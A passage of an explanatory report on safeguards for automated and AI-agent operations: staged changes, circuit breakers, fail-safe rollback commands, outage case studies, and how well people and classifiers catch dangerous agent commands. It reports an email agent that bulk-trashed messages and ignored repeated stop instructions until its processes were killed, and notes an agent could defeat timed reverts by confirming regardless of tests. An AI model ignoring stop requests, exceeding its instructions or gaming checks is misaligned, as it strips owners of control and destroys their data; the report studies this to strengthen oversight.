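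The following month was only a weak test of the programme. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reports a hardware fault in Dallas that caused errors for about 20 minutes, and a certificate problem that returned two days after Cloudflare had fixed it. On 12 June, Exame's *A internet caiu?* (2026) reported a fault in the customer dashboard, which Cloudflare said did not affect the delivery of stored content. None of these was a global collapse like November's. But a hardware fault provides little evidence about the safety of configuration changes, and it would take years without a similar outage to show that the programme works.

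### Limits for an agent that repairs things

Unlike the storage agent, which works through a finite list, a repair agent can keep trying for as long as the problem lasts. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a failing program on Kubernetes. The real fault is in a database that the program depends on, so each restart fails and adds to the disruption, though it might look reasonable on its own. He considers runaway loops of this kind the most likely harm in practice because they don't need an attacker.

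His design gives each agent and session a budget that limits tool calls, money spent and the number of changes in a given period. A gateway between the agent and its tools also limits the rate of requests. A circuit breaker hands the incident to a person if repairs to the same object repeatedly fail, if the policy rules repeatedly block the agent, or if a change fails to improve the signal that triggered the repair.

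The last of these conditions is useful because a repair command can succeed without fixing the problem. For example, if every restart finishes without an error while customers continue to see failures, a breaker that counts only failed commands will never trip. The design doesn't specify how many attempts or changes are too many, and the right numbers will depend on the system.

The design assumes that an attacker may have complete control of the agent, so the limits are enforced outside it. For instance, the gateway refuses any command to reduce a program's running copies to zero. The Kubernetes server applies the same rule in case the gateway is misconfigured. The agents also have narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and the temporary environments where they run code have no credentials.

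Nobody has yet shown that this combination works. The paper evaluates the design by matching ten types of threat to its safeguards and reasoning through four scenarios, including the restart loop. It reports no experiments, delay measurements or trial attacks. Podala Narasimha proposes such tests for future work, including one that would switch off the outer safeguards to see whether each inner one can stop a harmful command on its own.

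That test might well find a gap in the sample rule for the Kubernetes server, which applies only to requests made under the agents' own identities. In the full design, the agents can't contact the server directly, and separate tool servers make the changes under their own identities. The description of the full design extends the rule to those identities, but an operator who copied the sample as printed could lose the second barrier without noticing.

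Lack of testing is common in this field. Bilal and colleagues surveyed research up to August 2026 on AI agents in network and IT operations. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change live systems. They recommend staged release, limits on the amount of work and fixed conditions for reversal, but much of the support for these measures comes from older systems that don't use language models.

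### Rare and delayed harm

Small batches often miss rare faults. If only one of the 1,200 volumes were live, a first batch of 60 would miss it 95% of the time. Even if none of those 60 volumes is live, the result can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that nearly 5% of the list, or more than 50 volumes, is live.

A rare fault affects fewer volumes, but the damage also depends on what those volumes hold. The single live volume might hold a hospital's patient records. Batches treat all volumes alike, so the company has to identify the most valuable ones some other way and handle them separately, for example by leaving them until last or checking with their owners.

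Delayed harm is even harder to guard against. Google's systems deleted UniSuper's private cloud a year after an operator left a field blank, which is longer than any reasonable waiting period. A dry run could have caught the mistake if it had listed future effects as well as immediate ones, because a line such as "this private cloud will be deleted in one year" would have been hard to miss. For the customer with the old photographs, soft deletes like Atlassian's would help if the data stayed recoverable long enough.

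### Half-finished changes

Gradual changes can also create problems. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were updating database permissions a few machines at a time, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which machine ran it. Every five minutes, the network could recover or fail again. The engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page happened to go down at the same time. The failure became constant once all the database machines had the new permissions. If the company had changed them all at once, the cause might have been easier to find, though the file would still have brought down the network.

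Staged changes can still limit failures. Cloudflare staged the change to the database but not the file that the database produced. If the file had also gone to a few data centres first, the confusing failures would have stayed there. Staging protects only the systems that receive a change in stages, so engineers need to trace where the change's results go.

In other cases, a half-finished change is unacceptable whatever the engineers do downstream. A payment that leaves one account without reaching another is worse than no payment. Bilal and colleagues describe the same difficulty in computer networks, where finding a correct new configuration can be easier than reaching it without breaking connections on the way. Each step should therefore make sense on its own, and the system should complete it fully or not at all. Deleting volumes one by one usually meets this standard. But if a customer's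 database is spread over four volumes, deleting two could ruin the whole database, so the agent should delete all four as a single step.

AWS had already begun dividing its services into small partitions, which it calls cells, and after the S3 outage it brought forward the work of dividing the index. Engineers can test the recovery of a cell far more easily than the recovery of a whole region.

### Urgent repairs

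Waiting is riskier when a system is already failing or under attack. Cloudflare's December outage began when its engineers tried to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, before attackers could exploit it. The change went to the whole network at once. Haste caused the outage, but a slower release would have left customers exposed for longer.

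A simple calculation helps to decide how long to wait. Let *p* be the chance that the repair is faulty, *q* the chance that the wait would reveal the fault, *L* the harm that stopping would then prevent, and *D* the harm done by the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *D*

Suppose a repair has a 2% chance of being faulty, and a ten-minute wait would reveal four faults out of five. If stopping a faulty repair would save customers 10,000 hours of lost service, the wait would save 160 hours on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay itself causes less loss than that. Nobody knows these numbers exactly in an emergency, but rough guesses are enough to show that a short wait is often worthwhile when the repair reaches everyone at once. If the service is already down everywhere, a faulty repair can do less further damage and each minute of delay causes more loss, so acting sooner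 may be better.

An urgent repair can also go through the same stages with shorter waits. Cloudflare now says that near-instant changes to its whole network are useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Running a change in a single data centre for even one minute can reveal that it crashes the software immediately, as the November file did.

Restricted permissions can also slow repairs. During both of Cloudflare's global outages, security controls kept engineers from tools they needed, and some internal systems were down because they depended on the failing network. The company has since built backup access routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. An emergency route weakens least privilege, so it needs its own limits, such as a short expiry time and a record of who used it. The storage company has little reason to give its nightly agent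 such a route, because a deletion can nearly always wait until morning.

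## Fail-safe final commands: ending in a safe state

Suppose an automatic halt stops the storage agent after it has deleted 400 volumes. On average, about 17 of them belonged to current customers. The damage has stopped growing, but those customers still have no data, and the engineer on call doesn't know what went wrong. The run still needs a final command, which the company should have chosen before the run began.

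The term "fail-safe final command" can refer to two kinds of command, both of which should leave the system in a safe state. One is the closing command of every run, which undoes the run's changes unless a test confirms that they worked. The other is a command of last resort, which an operator gives to stop everything when a run has gone wrong and nobody understands why. The storage company would use the closing command every night and the command of last resort perhaps once in several years.

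### What counts as safe

Which state is safe depends on what the company most wants to protect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *fail safe* as a shutdown that prevents damage to data, property and life but may still cause a breach of security. Under its definition of *fail secure*, the system stays secure but may cause damage. For example, if the power fails during a fire, a fail-safe door unlocks so that people can get out, while a fail-secure door stays locked to keep intruders out.

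When the storage company can't tell who owns a volume, it can similarly keep the data and block all access until the owner comes forward. This protects the data from loss and from strangers, but a shop that needs the volume to take orders has to close in the meantime.

Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, can't stop and wait, so their designers have to keep the essential functions running through a failure. NIST's *fail soft* entry describes a partial shutdown, in which a system stops only the affected functions that are nonessential. For instance, a hospital's booking system could stop sending reminders but continue to take bookings.

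Organisations therefore have to choose the safe state for each system and each kind of failure. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* reproduces a NIST control that requires this choice. The accompanying guidance recommends preserving information about the system's state to make restarting easier. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* lists possible responses to a failure, such as restoring settings, shutting down processes, restarting the system or calling a person. The list also includes "doing nothing", which is the right response for an agent that has lost contact with the billing system.

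### Stopping, reverting and waiting

Engineers use several devices to reach a safe state, and they differ mainly in what triggers them and what they leave behind.

| Device | Trigger | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person or a monitor gives the command | Prevents further actions | Leaves completed changes in place |
| Rollback | A person or a monitor gives the command | Restores an earlier version | The earlier version may no longer fit the systems around it |
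| Timed automatic revert | Nobody confirms the change before a deadline | Restores the earlier version | Undoes a good change if someone forgets to confirm it |
| Dead-man's switch | A regular signal stops arriving | Stops or reverts, depending on the design | A lost signal can trigger it when nothing else is wrong |
| Delayed permanent deletion | A set period ends | Destroys data that people could restore until then | Destroys the wrong data if nobody notices in time |

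A dead-man's switch is named after the control that stops a train if the driver lets go of it. It resembles a timed revert, but it needs a signal throughout the run, while a timed revert needs only one confirmation.

A timed revert restores the old state if nobody responds, whereas a delayed deletion permanently removes the data. A delay is therefore only fail-safe if something else has to happen before the deletion becomes permanent.

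### A router that restores its old configuration

An engineer who changes a router's configuration from a distance can accidentally cut the connection they are using. They then have no way to send the command that would repair it. Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, part of the network equipment maker's documentation, describes a command called "commit confirmed" that deals with this problem:

1. The engineer edits a draft of the configuration while the router continues to run the old one.
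2. The engineer enters "commit confirmed". The router checks the draft for syntax errors, saves the old configuration and activates the new one for ten minutes.
3. The engineer tests the change, for example by logging in again and checking that traffic still flows.
4. If the tests succeed, the engineer enters a second commit command, and the new configuration stays.
5. If no confirmation arrives within the ten minutes, the router restores the old configuration, and the engineer can connect again.

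A fault that locks the engineer out also prevents the confirmation, and the missing confirmation triggers the repair, so the router doesn't have to diagnose the fault.

NETCONF, a standard that lets software configure network devices, includes the same mechanism. In the text quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), the default limit is again ten minutes, but the device must also restore the old configuration if it reboots or if the session that made the change ends early. The mechanism therefore also acts as a dead-man's switch. If a script's change is expected to break its own session, the script can attach an identifier to the change so that another session can confirm it later.

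An operator can also make several unconfirmed changes in a row, and each one restarts the timer. A proposed correction to the standard clarifies that if the timer runs out, the device should return to its state before the first of these changes. It adds that nobody can revert a change after the final confirmation. On a Juniper router, an engineer can still restore an earlier configuration by hand, because the router stores up to 49 of them.

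The protection this mechanism gives depends on the test that comes before the confirmation. Juniper accepts the "commit check" command as confirmation, and that command checks only the configuration. A script that runs it automatically after every change would make a faulty configuration permanent without testing whether the network still works. An AI agent could defeat the mechanism in the same way if it planned to confirm the change regardless of the test results. Ten minutes is also too short to reveal a fault in a task the network runs once a night.

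People sometimes forget to confirm a change that works. On a mailing list for network operators, Owen (2022) wrote that he sets an egg timer because he would otherwise forget. He complained that the router beeps only after it has removed his changes, and said a warning a minute earlier would be more useful. But he added that a single rollback command restores them. The safe default is worth this inconvenience because forgetting takes the operator only a minute to fix, while an unrecoverable router could require a journey to another city.

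### A database transaction that ends in rollback

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database makes permanent or cancels together. Suppose the storage company wants to remove 1,200 customer records from a MySQL database. A cautious script would open a transaction, delete the records, count the deletions and compare the total with the specification. It would send the command "commit" only if the numbers matched. Otherwise it would send "rollback", which would restore the records.

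The script could also crash before it sends either command. According to MySQL's *autocommit, Commit, and Rollback*, the database rolls back an unfinished transaction if the session ends while a setting called autocommit is off, so the script gets the safe result without doing anything. But autocommit is on by default, and it makes each successful statement permanent immediately unless the script has explicitly opened a transaction. A programmer used to a database with the safer default could delete 1,200 records and then find that "rollback" doesn't restore them.

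Some commands can't be undone even inside a transaction. MySQL's *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back* includes commands that create or drop databases and tables. MySQL also commits the open transaction when it receives certain commands, such as one that drops or empties a table. If the cleanup script deletes the 1,200 records and then drops a table it no longer needs, the deletions become permanent before the script has counted them. Such commands should run outside the transaction, after the count.

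The two mechanisms expose errors differently. During the router's ten minutes, the new configuration carries real traffic, so users can run into faults the engineer didn't think to test for. Other sessions can't see a transaction's changes until it commits, so before then customers are neither harmed by a wrong deletion nor able to report it. The database also locks the affected records until the transaction ends, so a script can keep a transaction open for the second it takes to count records, but hardly overnight while a colleague looks at them.

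### Ending the storage run

The storage company can divide each deletion into two steps, which gives a result similar to a database transaction even though its volumes can't be put in one. At 2 a.m., the agent blocks access to a volume and marks it for deletion in 30 days. The data stays where it is, and the company emails the customer a link that restores it. The agent's credential allows it to block and mark volumes but not to destroy them, which a separate program does with its own credential.

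During the 30 days, the company gets evidence it didn't have at 2 a.m. The shop finds within minutes that it can't take orders, and its owner calls. The storage system also records every attempt to read a blocked volume, including attempts by programs whose owners haven't noticed the errors yet.

On the thirtieth day, the second program checks whether the company's bank has received a payment from the customer since the account supposedly closed, whether anyone has tried to read the volume, and whether the customer has logged in or answered the email. It doesn't reread the "closed" flag or the billing system, because both contain the same stale information. If it finds any of these signs of activity, the volume stays and a person investigates. The volume also stays if the bank's records are unavailable, so a failed check can't cause a deletion.

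The customer with the old photographs may not open them for months, but a monthly payment would save them from deletion. A customer who pays once a year, never opens the volume and ignores the email could still lose everything. A longer delay would help some of these customers, but the company would have to store more volumes marked for deletion. If each night's list has about 1,200 volumes, a 30-day delay means storing about 36,000. The company also needs a faster route for legal requests to erase personal data, with its own check of who is asking.

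For emergencies, the company also needs a command that makes the storage system refuse all deletions, regardless of the credential used. This command has to stop the 30-day clocks too. Otherwise, volumes from earlier nights would keep disappearing while engineers investigated.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, had no fail-safe final command for its order router when the router went wrong on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

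The router took large "parent" orders from customers and divided them into smaller "child" orders for the stock exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003, but left the code on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. No second person checked the work, because Knight didn't require it.

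When the market opened, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. From 212 parent orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold, and it lost more than $460 million.

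From about 8 a.m., an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display it, so viewers had to know the figure already.

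Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and its technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working correctly, which left the old Power Peg code there to respond to the flag. Those servers then began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

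Reverting to the previous version is usually a sensible response to a fault that appears just after an update. It was unsafe here because the incoming orders carried a flag whose meaning had changed, and only the new code interpreted it correctly. An emergency stop would have worked even if nobody knew this. It would have left Knight with the shares it had already traded, but that would probably have been a much smaller problem after five minutes than after 45.

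Knight knew how to build automatic stops. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. After another desk accidentally traded on test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight changed the system involved so that it stopped quoting prices after a trade. The SEC criticised the firm for responding to such events with changes that would prevent only an exact repetition.

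### Kill functions in trading rules

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC said the rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital thresholds. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC's description doesn't mention a kill function, but a threshold that automatically blocks further orders serves much of the same purpose. Knight's $2 million limit would have worked this way if the firm had connected it to the router.

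The SEC also found that Knight's staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The lessons for other brokers in the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* include controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

European Union law is more explicit. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight, because the router would have sent new ones. The firm would also have had to disconnect the router, and the trades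 already made would have stood.

### Conditions for a command of last resort

The operator has to know in advance which state the command leads to and why that state is safe. Knight's engineers returned seven servers to a familiar version that wasn't safe. A company can test this by asking what would happen if the system stayed in the proposed state all weekend. If the storage company's system made no deletions for a weekend, the only effect would be fuller disks.

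The command must not require fresh judgement either. If the engineer has to find the cause first, the fault will continue in the meantime. The company should decide beforehand which signals justify a stop and allow the engineer on duty to give the command without asking a manager. It also has to accept some unnecessary stops, because an engineer who expects blame for a false alarm will hesitate.

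In an emergency, people press buttons twice, and two colleagues may give the same command without knowing about each other. The command should therefore have the same result however often they repeat it. "Block all deletions" does, but "go back one version" may not. For example, suppose an engineer fixes a fault on a Juniper router by restoring the previous configuration. The router then saves the faulty configuration as the previous one, so if a colleague repeats the command, the fault returns. It is safer to restore a specific saved file, such as the separate recovery configuration that these routers can store.

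The command must also be independent of the system it stops. A stop button inside the failing program, a backup on the volume that the agent deletes, or a login that needs the broken network may fail when it is needed. The software company PocketOS, for example, lost its backups together with its live data.

### Facebook loses its means of recovery

On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost the network that connects its data centres, and much of its equipment for repairing the network also stopped working. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that engineers doing routine maintenance had given a command to assess the network's capacity, but the command took down every connection between the data centres. A bug in an audit tool kept it from blocking the command. Communications of the ACM later asked for details of the tool, but Facebook declined to add anything, so outsiders don't know what the command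 or the bug was.

A fail-safe mechanism then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities run servers that translate names such as facebook.com into numerical internet addresses. If these servers can't reach the data centres, they stop announcing their own addresses to the rest of the internet, because the failure suggests that their connection is faulty. This is sensible when one facility has a problem, but that day the servers at every facility lost contact and stopped announcing their addresses. As a result, nobody could find Facebook's servers, even though the translation servers were still running.

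Each facility had followed its rule correctly but couldn't distinguish a local fault from a general one. A limit on how many facilities may withdraw at once might have saved some of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages, many of which broke when name lookups failed. It wouldn't have restored Facebook's apps, since the data centres were unreachable anyway.

The engineers couldn't connect remotely because the normal route was down, and so was the "out-of-band" network, a separate route for such emergencies. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures made it slow to get in and hard to change the equipment. According to Data Center Dynamics' *facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, employees were also locked out of their offices. The article gives the length of the outage as seven hours, while other reports give five or six.

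Facebook's locked doors and hardened equipment were fail-secure, and they delayed a repair even though no attacker was involved. Facebook considers this tradeoff worthwhile because the security helps every day and such outages should be rare. That seems reasonable for the doors, but it doesn't explain why the emergency network failed along with the main one.

Restoring the service was risky too. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook brought its services back gradually. The restart went well, which Facebook credits to its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills had never simulated the loss of the entire network between its data centres, so they had not prepared engineers to reach the equipment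 without it, and that took most of the day.

### Compensating for what nobody can undo

Some completed actions can't be rolled back, because their effects are already outside the system. A compensating action is a new action that offsets such an effect. For example, a company that has charged a customer twice can send a refund, and one that has emailed the wrong price can send a correction. Compensating actions can be expensive. Knight could not simply cancel millions of trades with other firms, but it could trade out of the unwanted positions, and it lost $460 million.

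For a workflow with several steps, the designer can prepare a compensating action for each step. Suppose an agent closes an account by cancelling the subscription, refunding the unused months and releasing the customer's web address for others to use. If the third step fails, the workflow reverses the first two in reverse order, charging the refund back and then renewing the subscription. Compensating actions can fail too, so the workflow has to record which ones it has completed and retry the others. It also has to detect repeated actions so that it doesn't, for example, send a refund twice.

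A compensating action rarely restores the original situation completely. A customer who paid twice may miss the rent before the refund arrives. If a company releases a web address, someone else may register it within a minute, and the company can't take it back. One agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking and then couldn't give the place back to them.

Messages and disclosed data are the hardest cases. A correction doesn't make people forget the first email, and some will read only the first. If an agent publishes a password, the company can change it so that the published one no longer works, but no later action can make a patient's published diagnosis secret again. The company can warn the patient, pay damages and ask websites to remove the text, but these steps only reduce the harm.

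It is therefore better to arrange the work so that fewer actions need compensation. The designer can put the irreversible step last, after every other step has succeeded. For example, the account-closing agent should release the web address only after the cancellation and the refund have gone through. An outbox that holds each email for ten minutes makes an irreversible action reversible for that time, much as the 30-day delay does for the volumes.

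### Stopping an AI agent

People give AI agents instructions in ordinary language, so they may assume they can stop them the same way. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, connected OpenClaw, the program from the gym case, to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began moving messages to the trash in bulk.

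Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do it, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

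These accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to her and describes the deletions as attempted. But she had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and the screenshot supports the main points.

Yue says that her large inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. This could explain why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored three messages she sent while it was working. The messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current task, or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise is part of the conversation,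 so it could also be lost in compaction.

A typed stop request works only if the agent receives it, understands it and complies. Ending the agent's process doesn't depend on the agent's response, because the operating system carries out the command. However, someone has to reach the computer, and Yue had to run through her home or office to do so. Commands the agent has already sent may still take effect, and some systems automatically restart a program that has ended. The agent may also leave a change half finished.

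Revoking the agent's credentials makes the email service refuse its further requests. The owner can do this from any device, and it stops forgotten copies of the agent that use the same credential. But some services continue to accept an access token until it expires. An agent with access to email, files and a bank account may also have a separate credential for each, so the owner needs a list of them before an emergency.

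An operator who can both revoke the credentials and end the process should usually revoke the credentials first, since that protects the data wherever the agent is running. Neither step restores deleted messages. To recover those, Yue depended on the agent having moved them to the trash, a form of delayed deletion, instead of erasing them at once.

### Returning to conventional control

An email agent can stop without a replacement, but when software that helps run a power station or water treatment plant stops, something else often has to take over. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published guidance with seven other agencies on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

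The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a fail-safe mechanism that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds in advance, so that the process switches back if the AI system's performance or safety falls too low. They should also define a known good state for the equipment and update their emergency procedures to cover how the AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. The agencies advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

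This approach lets the plant reach a safe state without shutting down. If an AI system adjusts the pumps in a water treatment plant to save electricity, the older controller can take over with fixed settings. The plant uses more power for a while, but people still have clean water. But the older controller has to be able to run without the AI system's data, and engineers have to maintain it even if they haven't needed it for years.

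The guidance is voluntary, and each operator sets its own thresholds because safety states and procedures differ by sector. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand. A plant could then have a documented manual mode that nobody on shift can use. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, temperature and vibration sensors, or their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong.

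## How often human reviewers catch a dangerous command

Several of the safeguards described so far depend on a person reading a request and refusing it if something is wrong. Replit's users have to read a notice before an update removes live data from their app, and the storage company could ask an engineer to approve each of tonight's 1,200 deletions. How well this works depends on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of faulty actions the reviewer stops. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which people approving an AI agent's commands had a catch rate of 13.6%.

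### One dangerous prompt in each session

Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command or, in auto mode, leave most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most plans would start in auto mode and cited the experiment as a main reason.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the command never ran.

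The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions got longer. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

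### How far to trust the result

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and someone who has looked after a database for years might read a command to delete it more closely than they did. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An agent's real mistakes often look more plausible because they arise from the task, such as deleting branches after a request to clean up.

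The storage company's 50 faulty deletions are even harder to spot, because each looks just like the other 1,150. Nothing in the commands shows that the customer is still paying, so a reviewer who reads only the commands will probably approve all 50. If the reviewer had an independent 5% chance of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and a single refusal might lead somebody to check the flag. But the chances are not independent, because the same information is missing from every command.

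Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was defending a change to its own product. Its article doesn't list the planted commands or report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier refused in the same sessions. Without that number, the 89% is hard to judge, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. The article also doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt was placed at random within a session. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

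These are good reasons not to assume that people always catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, but weaker reasons to think that reviewers do well. Even if people caught three times that share on their own systems, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic also supports the experiment with data from real use, though the comparison is less direct. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who work on production systems may prefer to approve commands themselves. Their sessions would then contain more serious accidents regardless of who reviewed the commands.

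### Why a rejection rate is not a catch rate

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. (In March, Anthropic had put the figure at 93%.) It is tempting to conclude that people catch only 3% of dangerous commands, but the rejection rate mixes dangerous and safe commands together:

rejection rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Here *d* is the share of commands that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of safe commands that the user refuses. Suppose that 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous. A user who refuses all 10, along with 290 safe commands, has a rejection rate of 3%, and so does a user who approves all 10 and refuses 300 safe ones. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the 10 dangerous commands, a rate of 0.1%. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which commands are dangerous, which is why the experimenters planted one.

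Anthropic's figures on plans also don't show how often reviewers catch a dangerous step. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read them, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

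Many commands never produce a prompt at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* connects this behaviour with harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative for a sensible decision. (Some cases involved both.)

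In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models. According to The Decoder, it found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* takes this as a sign that users develop a better sense of when to step in. That may be right, but users may also interrupt more because they have switched off the approval prompts and can no longer correct the agent by refusing a command. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions also differ from those who give up after ten. And the figures don't show whether users interrupt in time. A user can redirect the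 agent halfway through writing bad code, but interrupting it doesn't restore a volume it has already erased.

### Trusting the machine's suggestion

Psychologists studied how people fail at supervising machines long before coding agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Linda Skitka and her colleagues demonstrated it with simulated flight tasks in the late 1990s. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that instructions and training do not prevent it.

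In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents make these problems worse. The person who approves the commands is usually also the person who wants the job finished. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view (anchoring), and a permission prompt always shows the agent's proposal first.

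In an experiment in Singapore, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a visible defect, which made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

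Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review worked. An engineer who approves the storage company's list without checking it against the billing records may be as sure as one who has checked.

The catch rate of 39% is well above Anthropic's 13.6%, but the two tasks differ too much for one result to confirm or contradict the other. The participants in Singapore had to deliver working code and could spend several minutes testing it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and takes a second to answer. Their success also varied with the task, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so any single catch rate for human review hides large differences between tasks.

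### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Reviewers may also miss dangerous commands because such commands are rare. In 2005, the vision scientist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Searchers who seldom find anything learn to stop looking sooner. This is a concern for airport baggage screening, where nearly every bag is harmless, and it may apply to permission prompts, where nearly every command is safe. A reviewer who has approved 500 safe commands in a row may read the next one less carefully.

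Searching an image is different from reading a command, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the Singapore experiment found a similar pattern. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. It seems that the failure made people more alert and that a single success was enough to relax them again.

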